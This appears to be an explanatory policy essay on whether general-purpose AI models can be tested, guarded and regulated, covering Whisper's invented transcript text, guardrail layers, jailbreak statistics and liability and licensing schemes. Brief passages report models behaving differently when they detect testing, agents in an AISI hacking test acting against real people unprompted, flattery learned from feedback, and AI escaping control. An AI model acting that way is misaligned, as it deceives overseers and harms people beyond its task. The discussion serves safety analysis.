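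Gebru has since restated the argument with an analogy: nobody designs a single vehicle to carry either one passenger or a hundred, by land or by sea. She contrasts speech recognition, where the input is constrained and the developer knows how the output should relate to it, with ChatGPT, which accepts any input and can produce any output. She concludes that this way of building AI "is never going to be safe".

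The argument depends on two disputable assumptions: that a standard of correct behaviour can come only from an intended use, and that a product is unsafe if nobody can test it against such a standard.

### Invented text in Whisper's transcripts

Gebru's main example is again OpenAI's Whisper. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the model made things up. The figures date from 2023, and OpenAI has since changed the model.

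The team used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. When Whisper invented text, the words usually differed each time, so the team transcribed the recordings twice and checked the passages that differed by hand against what the speaker had said. They confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4 per cent. The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses any invention that came out the same both times.

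Thirty-eight per cent of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent for the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses are the cause, because people with aphasia pause for longer and Whisper may have filled the silence with words.

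A rate of 1.4 per cent sounds low, but each recording was only about a sentence long. Suppose a doctor's note runs to 40 sentences and the errors are independent. The chance that it contains at least one invented passage is then

1 − 0.986⁴⁰ ≈ 43%

The usual measure of accuracy counts wrong words, which hides this problem. Transcribing "orchestra violins" as "orchestra violence" counts much the same as inventing a killing, although any reader can spot the first mistake. Whisper did well on this measure, but more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers told reporters that it made up whole passages, according to Fortune (2024).

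OpenAI updated Whisper late in 2023. When the team retried the 187 recordings that December, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of them. To check for new failures, the team also retried 250 recordings chosen at random and found one. Rival services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing comparable on the 187 recordings. The team had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison slightly favors its rivals.

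This evidence supports Gebru's claim that a new way of building speech recognition brought a new kind of error. Koenecke and colleagues also suspect that Whisper's reliance on generative language modelling caused the errors. But because transcription has a correct answer, outsiders could find the fault, measure it and confirm that an update had removed most of it. A chatbot's users often have nothing to compare its answer with. Gebru points out that doctors may be in the same position, because nobody can check a note if the recording no longer exists.

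### Testing an open-ended product

Like a general AI model, a computer has no single intended use. People use the same laptop to do their accounts, compose music and steal passwords, and nobody concludes that laptops can't be tested. The web is even more open-ended, so generality alone can't make a product unfit for sale.

Gebru could answer that a computer's hardware has an exact specification, so engineers can check that the processor adds and stores numbers correctly, and that each program has its own purpose and tests. No document specifies the right answer to every question someone might ask a language model. But a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a general model knows what the assistant is for and can test it for that, much as developers test a program that runs on a computer. The engineering argument is much stronger against a chatbot that a company sells to the public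 for any use.

Testers can check a model for forbidden behaviour even if it has no intended use. To find out whether it will help someone make a biological weapon, for example, they need to know about such weapons and how people might ask for help.

Testers can estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use by running a sample of typical requests and counting the bad answers. If n requests produce no failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A clean run of 3,000 requests therefore suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. To show that fewer than one in a billion goes wrong, testers would need three billion clean results.

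The rule applies only if future requests resemble the sample, and they may not. People find new uses, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Developers therefore also use red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model as an adversary would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or access.

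Models are also increasingly likely to recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars once passed emissions tests because engineers had deliberately written software that recognised test conditions. A language model can learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. This is a more serious problem for testers than the lack of a defined purpose, because a larger sample of tests doesn't solve it.

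### What each guardrail does

Guardrails act at different points, from the collection of training data to the aftermath of an accident.

| Guardrail | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Before training | Removes text or images that would teach the model something dangerous |
| Safety training | After the main training | Teaches the model to give answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, and to refuse harmful requests |
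| Input and output filters | Around the model, during use | Check each request before the model receives it and each answer before the user does |
| Access rules | Between the company and its customers | Decide who may use the model, and suspend people who misuse it |
| Monitoring | During and after use | Looks for signs of misuse or, in an agent, for actions that someone should stop |
| Incident reporting | After something goes wrong | Tells regulators and other developers what happened |

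If a developer leaves virology papers out of the training data, the model will be less able to help with dangerous biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this kind of filtering as effective for broad fields of knowledge but less so for narrow behaviours. Filtering billions of documents is expensive and produces mistakes, and a paper that helps an attacker may also help someone developing a vaccine.

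The main method of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust its parameters so that highly rated answers become more likely. People like praise, so the method can produce flattery. A model may praise a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables. Developers also train models on examples of successful attacks, but they have to find an attack before they can train against it.

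Filters are separate programs, some of which are language models themselves. They add to the cost of every answer, and even a rare mistake affects many people. Suppose people send a billion requests a day and one in 100,000 is malicious. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest stops 9,500 malicious requests and about five million harmless ones. A company can reduce the number of wrongly blocked requests by filtering only sensitive subjects, or by sending doubtful cases to a slower and more careful check.

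Companies can restrict access to a model by checking customers' identities and releasing it in stages, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos from wide release. These restrictions work only while the company runs the model on its own computers, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

Monitoring matters most for agents because they take actions. A monitor can hold up a payment or a deletion until a person approves it, though people who approve hundreds of actions a day tend to stop reading them. Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't affect the outside world, but this limits the work it can do as well as the harm.

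In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from its own work. AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which nobody had asked them to do. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access, added live monitoring, redesigned its tests and then resumed most of the work. Incident reporting worked in that others could learn from the mistake, but the test itself had caused the incident, so testing dangerous abilities also carries risk.

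Because every guardrail misses something, developers combine them. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, gets through. That assumption of independence is optimistic, because a request that gets past one layer may well be more likely to get past the others. If the second and third layers each stop only half of what reaches them, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 40. The number of layers is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody tests them together.

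These guardrails also don't cover every harm in premise 2. Filtering answers doesn't reduce market power, and it slightly increases electricity use. Data selection can protect privacy, but only if developers remove personal details as well as dangerous knowledge. The companies' own safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and autonomous AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they give less attention to unlawful surveillance and to sexual images made without consent. The value of g therefore varies by harm, and may be high for instructions on making weapons but close to zero for the concentration of computing power.

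Most guardrails also cover only public use. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. This matters for the loss-of-control argument because companies use their strongest models internally first. The AI Security Institute likewise warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Companies can monitor their own agents, so this is more a failure to use guardrails than a limit on what guardrails can do.

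### A proof about perfect guardrails

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves a limit on what any filter can do. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that examines an output and the request that led to it, and always decides whether to block or pass the output. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

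The main theorem applies to a model that can produce any finite string of characters. An exact guard exists for such a model if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a given output is forbidden. If the policy is decidable, that algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can determine whether a string is forbidden by searching for a request that makes the model produce it, then running the guard. The search always succeeds eventually because the model can produce every string, so the policy is decidable.

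Two small policies show the difference. The first forbids any text that contains one of ten phrases. An exact guard for this policy only has to search the text for each phrase. The second forbids any computer program that would delete the user's files. For any calculation, we can write a program that performs it and then deletes the files if the calculation finishes. If a guard could judge every program of this kind correctly, we could use it to determine which calculations finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all calculations. Running the program first doesn't solve the problem, because a calculation that has run for a year may still finish later.

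Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a list of corrections could make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard can still block every forbidden output, but only by also blocking infinitely many harmless ones.

Amer and colleagues deny that this makes guardrails ineffective. The theorem is about which outputs are possible, not how often they occur, and a guard may be wrong only about strings that nobody will ever see. They show that, for any given pattern of use, some guard lets through nothing forbidden and wrongly blocks an arbitrarily small share of outputs. Such a guard passes the permitted outputs on a long but finite list and blocks everything else. Nobody could compile that list in practice, but its existence shows that the theorem implies no minimum error rate.

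Real models also stop at some maximum length, so they can produce only finitely many outputs, and an exact guard therefore exists in principle. It may be far too large to build, but the theorem does not address the resources a guard would require.

Another option is to control what a program does instead of predicting it. A monitor that observes every action and can stop any of them can enforce a rule against deleting files exactly, by blocking each attempt to delete one. No inspection of the program's text could do this. The method works when the harm is a definite action that the monitor can recognise, but not when the harm comes from what the program tells someone.

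The theorem is also weak as an argument for restricting large models because its condition depends on which strings a model can produce, regardless of the model's size. A small language model, or a program that prints random characters, meets the condition just as GPT-6 Astra does. Walmart's survey sorter does not, because it can only choose among 16 topics. The theorem is therefore about open-ended output, and if it justified banning large chatbots, it would also justify banning small ones.

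Amer and colleagues say that their proof cannot be used to decide whether a technology "must be prohibited". They recommend that rules specify a tolerated error rate for a stated use and kind of attacker, because no output filter can exactly satisfy a rule that an AI system must never cause harm. They also warn that blocking an answer can itself cause harm. For example, a security tool that refuses to discuss an unfamiliar weakness may leave its users exposed to it.

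### Measured performance

If guardrails cannot be perfect, it is useful to know how often they fail. The AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. That time rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours (UKTN, 2025), over several generations of models (Computer Weekly). The institute found the increase only for some models and some kinds of request.

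That is a real improvement, but its value depends on the attacker. Needing several hours of expert work will deter a casually curious person, but a determined group can put in many times that effort and share whatever it finds. Skilled people can still defeat the safeguards, as they did on every system covered by the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also finds that oversight of AI agents is getting harder.

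The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still relatively often. It mentions a public contest that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, so roughly one in 30 succeeded. That rate would be tolerable for a filter on rude jokes but very poor for one that blocks help with weapons.

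Filters can greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 86 per cent of a set of artificially generated attacks succeeded against an older Claude model without filters, and that new filters on its inputs and outputs cut this to 4.4 per cent. The filters refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and needed about 24 per cent more computing. If the same rate applied to a billion ordinary requests a day, the filters would refuse an extra 3.8 million of them.

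Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that describe how they built and tested a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, reported a harmless response to 98.76 per cent of requests that broke the company's rules, against 97.27 per cent for the previous version. The failure rate therefore fell by more than half, from 2.73 per cent to 1.24 per cent. However, most of the requests were plain ones rather than the work of skilled attackers. Both models are also now old, and companies that write their own tests can choose how difficult to make them.

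Independent evidence is scarcer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that developers vary widely in how much they reveal about their safeguards, and that few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. One study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies had kept them unevenly. But some of the promises have had consequences. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had reached a dangerous level of ability.

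These results contradict the claim that nobody can test general models. Testers have found and measured failures, and many of the figures have since improved. But models are also becoming more capable, so the remaining failures may do more damage, and the total expected harm can grow even if guardrails stop a larger share of attacks each year. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks.

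### How much failure is acceptable

Bengio, who also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The lack of a guarantee does not imply that the risk is unacceptable, though supporters of restriction often treat such statements as decisive. Airliners are not guaranteed to land safely either, but aviation regulators set a numerical limit on risk, which is about one in a billion flight hours for the most serious failures of an aircraft's systems. AI companies' safety frameworks usually contain no such limit, so it is hard to judge whether a measured failure rate is low enough.

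The right number depends on the harm. Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for deliberate misuse. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guardrails, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ

Suppose people use a model a billion times a year and its guardrails stop 99.9 per cent of misuse attempts, so σ is one in 1,000. With invented figures for the other quantities, the same guardrails give very different results for a scam message and an engineered pandemic.

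| | Scam message | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 million | 100 |
| Attempts that get through | 10,000 | 0.1 on average |
| Loss from each | $20 | 10 million lives |
| Expected loss a year | $200,000 | 1 million lives |

The guardrails work very well against scams. Without them the losses would be $200 million, and a bank or an insurer can compensate the remaining victims. The developer can also study the 10,000 failures to improve the filter. For the pandemic, the same guardrails leave about a 9.5 per cent chance each year (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) that at least one attempt gets through. Nobody can reverse the result, and people may learn of the flaw only after the disaster.

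The pandemic column gives the risk if everyone who gets past the guardrails succeeds. But an attacker would also need materials, a laboratory and skill, and governments can control some of these. If only one in 100 of those who got the information could use it, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Controls outside the model may therefore matter as much as guardrails inside it. They cannot be relied on in the same way against loss of control, because a system that escaped might get around them too.

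The guardrails alone would have to fail less than once in a million attempts to reduce the chance of a forbidden output in the pandemic case to one in 10,000 a year. By the sampling rule above, testers would need about three million realistic attacks without a single success to show this. So far, expert attackers have found a way through every system in the institute's published tests. On present evidence, premise 3 is weak for mild and frequent harms, which people can count and repair, and much stronger for rare and irreversible ones. A ban could also fail, so its supporters have to show that it would fail less often than the guardrails do.

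## How regulation could make large models not worth building

Premise 4 is that restriction can work. A government can get rid of large general-purpose models without banning them by name if it makes them so costly or risky to sell that developers choose to build something else.

Yoshua Bengio briefly made this argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2024. The committee was studying Bill C-27, which included a proposed AI law but never passed. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, asked whether the bill's provisions on general-purpose systems went too far, since a company in his district was only training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. Bengio said they did not. He said general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if people misused them, and more oversight "will also be an encouragement for developers to create more specialized systems", according to the House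 of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 108* (2024).

Bengio added that most users in business, science and medicine want a system for one kind of question, and that developers can make such a system by narrowing a large language model. The second point weakens the first, because if companies make specialised products this way, somebody still has to train the general models. Heavier oversight may therefore change what companies sell more than what they build.

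Todd Bailey, general counsel of the Canadian organisation Scale AI, told the committee that the focus on general-purpose technology was "a little bit misguided" because smaller language models could do some of the same harm, or worse. He also said, according to openparliament.ca, that innovation moves toward smaller, cheaper technology when things get too big and expensive. If so, regulation would only have to speed up a change already under way. But the leading laboratories have since grown enormously by selling large general models, so regulators would probably have to intervene much more strongly than Bailey's remark suggests.

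### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts interpret reasonable care narrowly, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car. It would ask whether an AI company ran the usual tests, but not whether the company should have built the model. A developer could therefore follow standard practice, cause serious harm and pay nothing.

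Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Everyone responsible for such a system would be liable for the harm and would have to settle among themselves who pays what. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

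Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system meets any one of these conditions, which Aguirre calls safe harbours:

- It uses at most a tenth of the compute that his caps allow.
- It is weak, meaning roughly that it performs below human experts at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited range of tasks.
- It is passive, so that it can do little without direct human control, even after modest changes.
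- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

A company that wanted to avoid strict liability could therefore narrow its product, remove the autonomy or train a smaller model. The compute condition is the easiest to exploit, because the developer only has to supply credible compute estimates. A general agent trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP would avoid strict liability even if it was very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming in 2024 although it almost certainly used less compute than this threshold.

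Liability also works badly when harm is spread thinly or has many causes. Weil notes that nobody could sue over AI-generated election interference. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that judges and juries without particular expertise would write the first real standards for AI. That objection is fair against negligence law, where a court must decide what reasonable care is, but weaker against strict liability, where the court mainly decides who caused the harm and how much it cost.

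### When liability changes a company's choice

Suppose a company can build either a general assistant or a specialised program that checks contracts. The figures are invented.

| Per year | General assistant | Contract checker |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500 million | $200 million |
| Costs | $300 million | $80 million |
| Profit before liability | $200 million | $120 million |
| Expected harm to other people | $150 million | $1 million |
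| Profit under negligence law | $185 million | $119.9 million |
| Profit if the general assistant is strictly liable | $50 million | $119.9 million |

The general assistant has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $15 billion, so its expected harm is $150 million a year. Under negligence law, victims prove fault one time in ten, so the company expects to pay only $15 million and builds the general assistant. Under strict liability, it expects to pay the full $150 million, while the contract checker stays under negligence law because it is narrow. The company now earns more than twice as much by building the contract checker as it would by building the general assistant.

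This works only if the company can pay. If it has $3 billion and no insurance, an accident costs it $3 billion at most, and its expected payout falls to $30 million. The general assistant then earns $170 million and is again the better choice. A government could require insurance, since an insurer that had to cover the full $15 billion would charge at least $150 million a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the liability system as operating through insurance in practice. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

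Weil proposes charging companies for near misses. If an AI system caused minor harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, the damages for each would need to be $10 billion, which a very rich company could pay. If only ten occur, the damages for each would need to be $1 trillion. The method therefore fails if the first serious accident comes with little warning, as it might if a system behaved well until it was strong enough to escape control.

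High revenue can make the rule ineffective even when the company pays its liability in full. If the general assistant keeps its 40 per cent profit margin and its expected liability stays at $150 million, it becomes more profitable than the contract checker once its revenue passes $675 million (0.4 × 675 − 150 = 120). If harm grew along with sales, liability would take 30 cents of every dollar of revenue, but the general assistant would still be more profitable above $1.2 billion.

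The leading laboratories are far above both figures. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year. At its adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, Anthropic would earn about $10.2 billion a year. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A 1 per cent yearly chance of losing all of this is an expected loss of about $1.5 billion a year. On these figures, liability would give Anthropic a financial reason to switch only if specialised products preserved at least 86 per cent of its profit (1 − 1.466 ÷ 10.2).

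The real deterrent would be stronger because the calculation leaves out future profits, which shareholders would also lose if the company collapsed. It would also be stronger if the chance of disaster were above 1 per cent. But the effect of liability depends heavily on premise 1. If specialised products can earn nearly as much as general ones, a modest rule can change what companies build, but if specialised products earn half as much, even the threat of bankruptcy may not be enough.

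Current profit may not determine whether companies build large models. Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, yet it has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Investors accept losses when they expect larger profits later. To deter them, a liability rule would have to lower those expectations, which is difficult if investors think a future government will repeal it.

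Economic theory gives some support for preferring liability to bans. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models two competing technologies whose harms are unknown at first, and assumes that people learn about a harm only by using the technology. Liability often works better than prohibition in this model because it makes companies take the risk into account without forcing them to abandon a technology that may turn out to be harmless. However, Gans also assumes that the worst harm is no greater than the value of two steps of technical progress. This assumption is reasonable for many kinds of pollution, but it excludes the catastrophes that worry Aguirre and Miotti.

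### Paying for data and deleting models

A rule that developers must pay for training data would raise the cost of models that need a lot of it, by an amount that depends almost entirely on the price. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If a book contains 100,000 tokens, that is 3 cents a token. At that price, 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Apertus, would cost $450 billion, and nobody would train a large model. At $10 per million tokens, the same text would cost $150 million, less than a quarter of the estimated chip rental for Grok 4. The market price would probably be much nearer the lower figure, because the settlement concerned pirated copies.

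Developers who had to pay for training text would license the most useful text, rely more on works out of copyright, and use existing models to generate new text. They could spread the cost of the licences over everything a general model does. A small company that builds a specialised language model has fewer sales to spread it over, so a payment requirement could even favour general models. A consent requirement is stricter because people can refuse at any price, but it depends on whether scraping without consent is unlawful, which courts and regulators have not settled.

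A regulator can also order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the developer of the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition algorithms developed with users' photos. For a leading laboratory, losing the training run would matter less than the interruption to sales. A 10 per cent chance of having to repeat a run like Grok 4's adds an expected cost of $70 million in chip rental. But if a company with Anthropic's revenue had nothing to sell for three months, it would lose $17 billion in revenue, so a 10 per cent chance of that adds an expected loss of $1.7 billion.

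Companies could protect themselves against a deletion order by keeping an older, lawfully trained model in reserve. They would also take more care over their data, which the privacy argument supports, but the threat of deletion gives them no reason to build specialised models instead of general ones. A deletion order comes too late if the developer has already published the model's parameters or other companies have distilled it. Regulators may also hesitate to delete a system that hospitals and banks rely on, and developers who expect this have less reason to obey the law.

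### Licences and compute caps

Bengio also proposed licensing to Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Developers of systems above a certain capability level would first report their safety measures and test results to a government registry. The regulator would use these reports to set permit conditions, and developers would have to demonstrate safety even before they finished training. He compared this to the rules for medicines and bridges. He said it would put the burden on developers "with the billions required" to build such systems rather than on taxpayers.

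The burden of proof can matter more than the licence fee. If nobody knows how dangerous a model is, negligence law lets the developer sell it until a victim proves it is dangerous, while a licensing law keeps it off the market until the developer shows it is safe enough. Showing that a dangerous failure is very rare can be expensive, because it can take millions of tests. A specialised model with a fixed range of outputs would usually need fewer kinds of test.

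Aguirre sets out five tiers of requirements, based on how many of his three properties a system has.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use; perhaps an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and independent audits |
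| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk, proof of control and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Lifting the prohibition in RT-4 would require an international agreement. In the other tiers, a developer can reduce its obligations by removing a property from its model. But the scheme does not always favour specialised models. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality and AlphaFold as strong only in intelligence, so both belong in RT-1. Someone who objects to generality itself, as Gebru does, would want GPT-4 to face much heavier requirements than AlphaFold.

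Under his definition, a system is autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks without much supervision. This partly answers the objection that a short program can turn a chatbot into an agent, because such a chatbot would already count as autonomous. The leading chatbots of 2026 therefore probably belong in RT-3, and their developers can't currently give the guarantees that RT-3 requires.

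A licensing requirement can range from an added cost, if every applicant gets a licence, to an effective ban, if nobody can. American nuclear power is a warning about the second possibility. Weil says that capped liability and prescriptive regulation together "almost entirely stifled" its development, although nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas. Gans puts more weight on the fear that followed the Three Mile Island accident. Either way, a country can largely stop building a technology without prohibiting it, and can be left with a more harmful alternative.

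Aguirre's two compute caps leave the regulator less discretion. The first limits the total compute that goes into any output of a model to 10²⁷ FLOP. The second limits the speed at which a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Both caps could change as experts learn more. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, along with estimates of the energy and money each output takes.

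The first cap is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so it would stop models from growing much further but wouldn't make existing ones illegal or unprofitable. The cap would have to be hundreds or thousands of times lower to satisfy Gebru or Hao. Aguirre closes one loophole by counting the compute used to train a large teacher model toward the total for any small model distilled from it.

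Aguirre expects companies under a compute cap to spend their money on making smaller systems better, more varied and more specialised. A developer might use half its allowed compute for general training and half for a narrower range of tasks. The resulting specialist would still be broadly capable, which could satisfy Aguirre but not someone who wants general models to disappear. Developers could also look for ways to get more capability from each operation, which would force the regulator to keep lowering the cap. The cap would also need checks on computing abroad.

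*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes limiting how fast a technology grows. People learn about its dangers partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting, and scaling up may be irreversible. In their model, a speed limit that adapts to what people learn gives the best protection in the worst case. A company facing such a limit would still have good reason to build a very large model later.

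### Electricity prices and public money

Raising the price of electricity is the weakest of these options. Even a substantial carbon tax would barely change the cost of a training run like Grok 4's. Doubling the cost of that run would require adding $700 million to the price of 490 million kilowatt-hours, or about $1.43 per kilowatt-hour, while American industry pays around 8 cents. If the charge applied to everybody, aluminium smelters would close long before AI laboratories did. If it applied only to data centres, it would also raise the cost of hospital records systems and video calls. Developers would mostly respond by buying more efficient chips and moving to places with cheap power.

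Governments could also make specialised models more attractive to develop by requiring public bodies to buy the narrowest system that does a job, which would guarantee these models a market. But a supplier could fine-tune a large general model, restrict it to one task and win the contract. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover how the supplier trained the underlying model as well as what the product does.

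Bengio has also recommended public investment. He later told Canadian legislators that the government could invest in AI "that's more like a tool", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Industry and Technology*. Renting the chips for one training run like Grok 4's would cost as much as renting them for about 175,000 runs like AlphaFold 2's. But specialised projects usually lack data more than chips, so a public fund would achieve more by paying for experiments and recordings.

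Funding alternatives does not remove the large models, and customers may use both. Gans also finds a reason for governments to put more research into the leading technology instead. If they improve it enough, its benefits may outweigh its harms without anyone having to switch. This reasoning supports funding safer general models, though it again depends on the harm being limited.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals and light bulbs

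Supporters of restriction often hope that a rule will lead to the substitutes needed to comply with it. The best evidence for this comes from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve CFCs by 1998. Production and use fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

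Research on substitutes for CFCs grew after the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which counts against the common account that the protocol was easy because industry already had them. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs, and compared them with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Before 1987 there were few patents on the substitutes and no upward trend. She found that the protocol increased patents by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which used a weighted mix of the other chemicals as a closer comparison, gave increases of 135 and 180 per cent.

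Patents rose gradually after the treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had already had the inventions and kept them secret until the treaty, patents should have jumped immediately. Consumer pressure does not explain the increase either, because patents rose about as much for molecules that consumers never encountered.

The common account is correct for spray cans. The US banned CFCs in most of them in 1978, when manufacturers could simply switch to pumps, and the ban led to hardly any new research. Refrigeration was harder because, although chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, they still had to test them for toxicity and adapt them to thousands of machines. The Montreal Protocol gave companies a reason to do this work, and its restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty made the threatened cuts credible. As the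 substitutes improved, governments tightened the target from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out.

In AI, sorting documents is like the spray can, because small specialised models already do it well and a rule would mostly speed up their adoption. Advanced mathematics and long, varied tasks are more like refrigeration, but refrigeration had a list of 14 promising substitutes and nobody has such a list for these tasks. A compute cap also differs from the protocol, which restricted the chemicals that did the damage. Compute only roughly indicates danger, so the research a cap encourages could produce equally dangerous models that need less compute.

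A law can end a product without naming it. In 2007, for example, the US Congress limited the power a light bulb could use for a given brightness. From 2012, a bulb as bright as the old 100-watt type could use no more than 72 watts. Traditional bulbs couldn't meet the limit, but substitutes already existed. Halogen bulbs could meet it, as could compact fluorescent bulbs, which many people disliked but which had been on sale since the 1980s.

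Light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which eventually took over the market, were barely available for homes in 2007. The same law set up a prize for an LED replacement for the 60-watt bulb, which Philips won in 2011. Manufacturers were also improving LEDs for phones and televisions, and other countries had their own standards, so it is hard to know how much the American rule contributed. The first Trump administration blocked a stricter limit due in 2020, but LEDs continued to spread, since a rule hardly matters once a substitute is cheaper and better.

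Light bulbs and refrigerants each have one main job, so a buyer can tell whether a replacement works. People value a general-purpose model partly for tasks they haven't thought of yet, and no single specialised product replaces that. Gans gives the car as a less encouraging precedent. Electric and petrol cars were both on the road around 1900, and petrol won. People knew for decades that petrol cars polluted more, but the industry had improved them so much that switching had become very expensive. General-purpose AI may already have a similar lead.

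### Compliance costs and large firms

Rules meant to discourage large models may instead protect the companies that build them. Suppose testing, audits and lawyers cost every developer of general models $20 million a year. That is 0.03 per cent of sales for a company with Anthropic's revenue, but 40 per cent for a start-up with $50 million in sales. The start-up would close, leaving Anthropic with one fewer competitor. General models would then be worth building only for the largest companies, which are the ones the law's supporters most wanted to restrain.

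In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) adds that large companies help to write the rules because each has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public has little. He would rely mainly on general laws against fraud and injury. He also complains that regulation pushes innovation into areas the law tolerates, even if other areas would be more fruitful. Bengio wants regulation to redirect innovation, so the two disagree mainly about whether legislators can tell which direction is better. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) warn that overly strict rules reduce experimentation.

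The objection is strong against licences and paperwork, whose cost depends little on a company's size. It is much weaker against a compute cap or charges that grow with the harm, such as strict liability with compulsory insurance. Legislators can also exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying rules for the most advanced AI only to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. This would spare start-ups but give companies just below the limit a reason to stay there.

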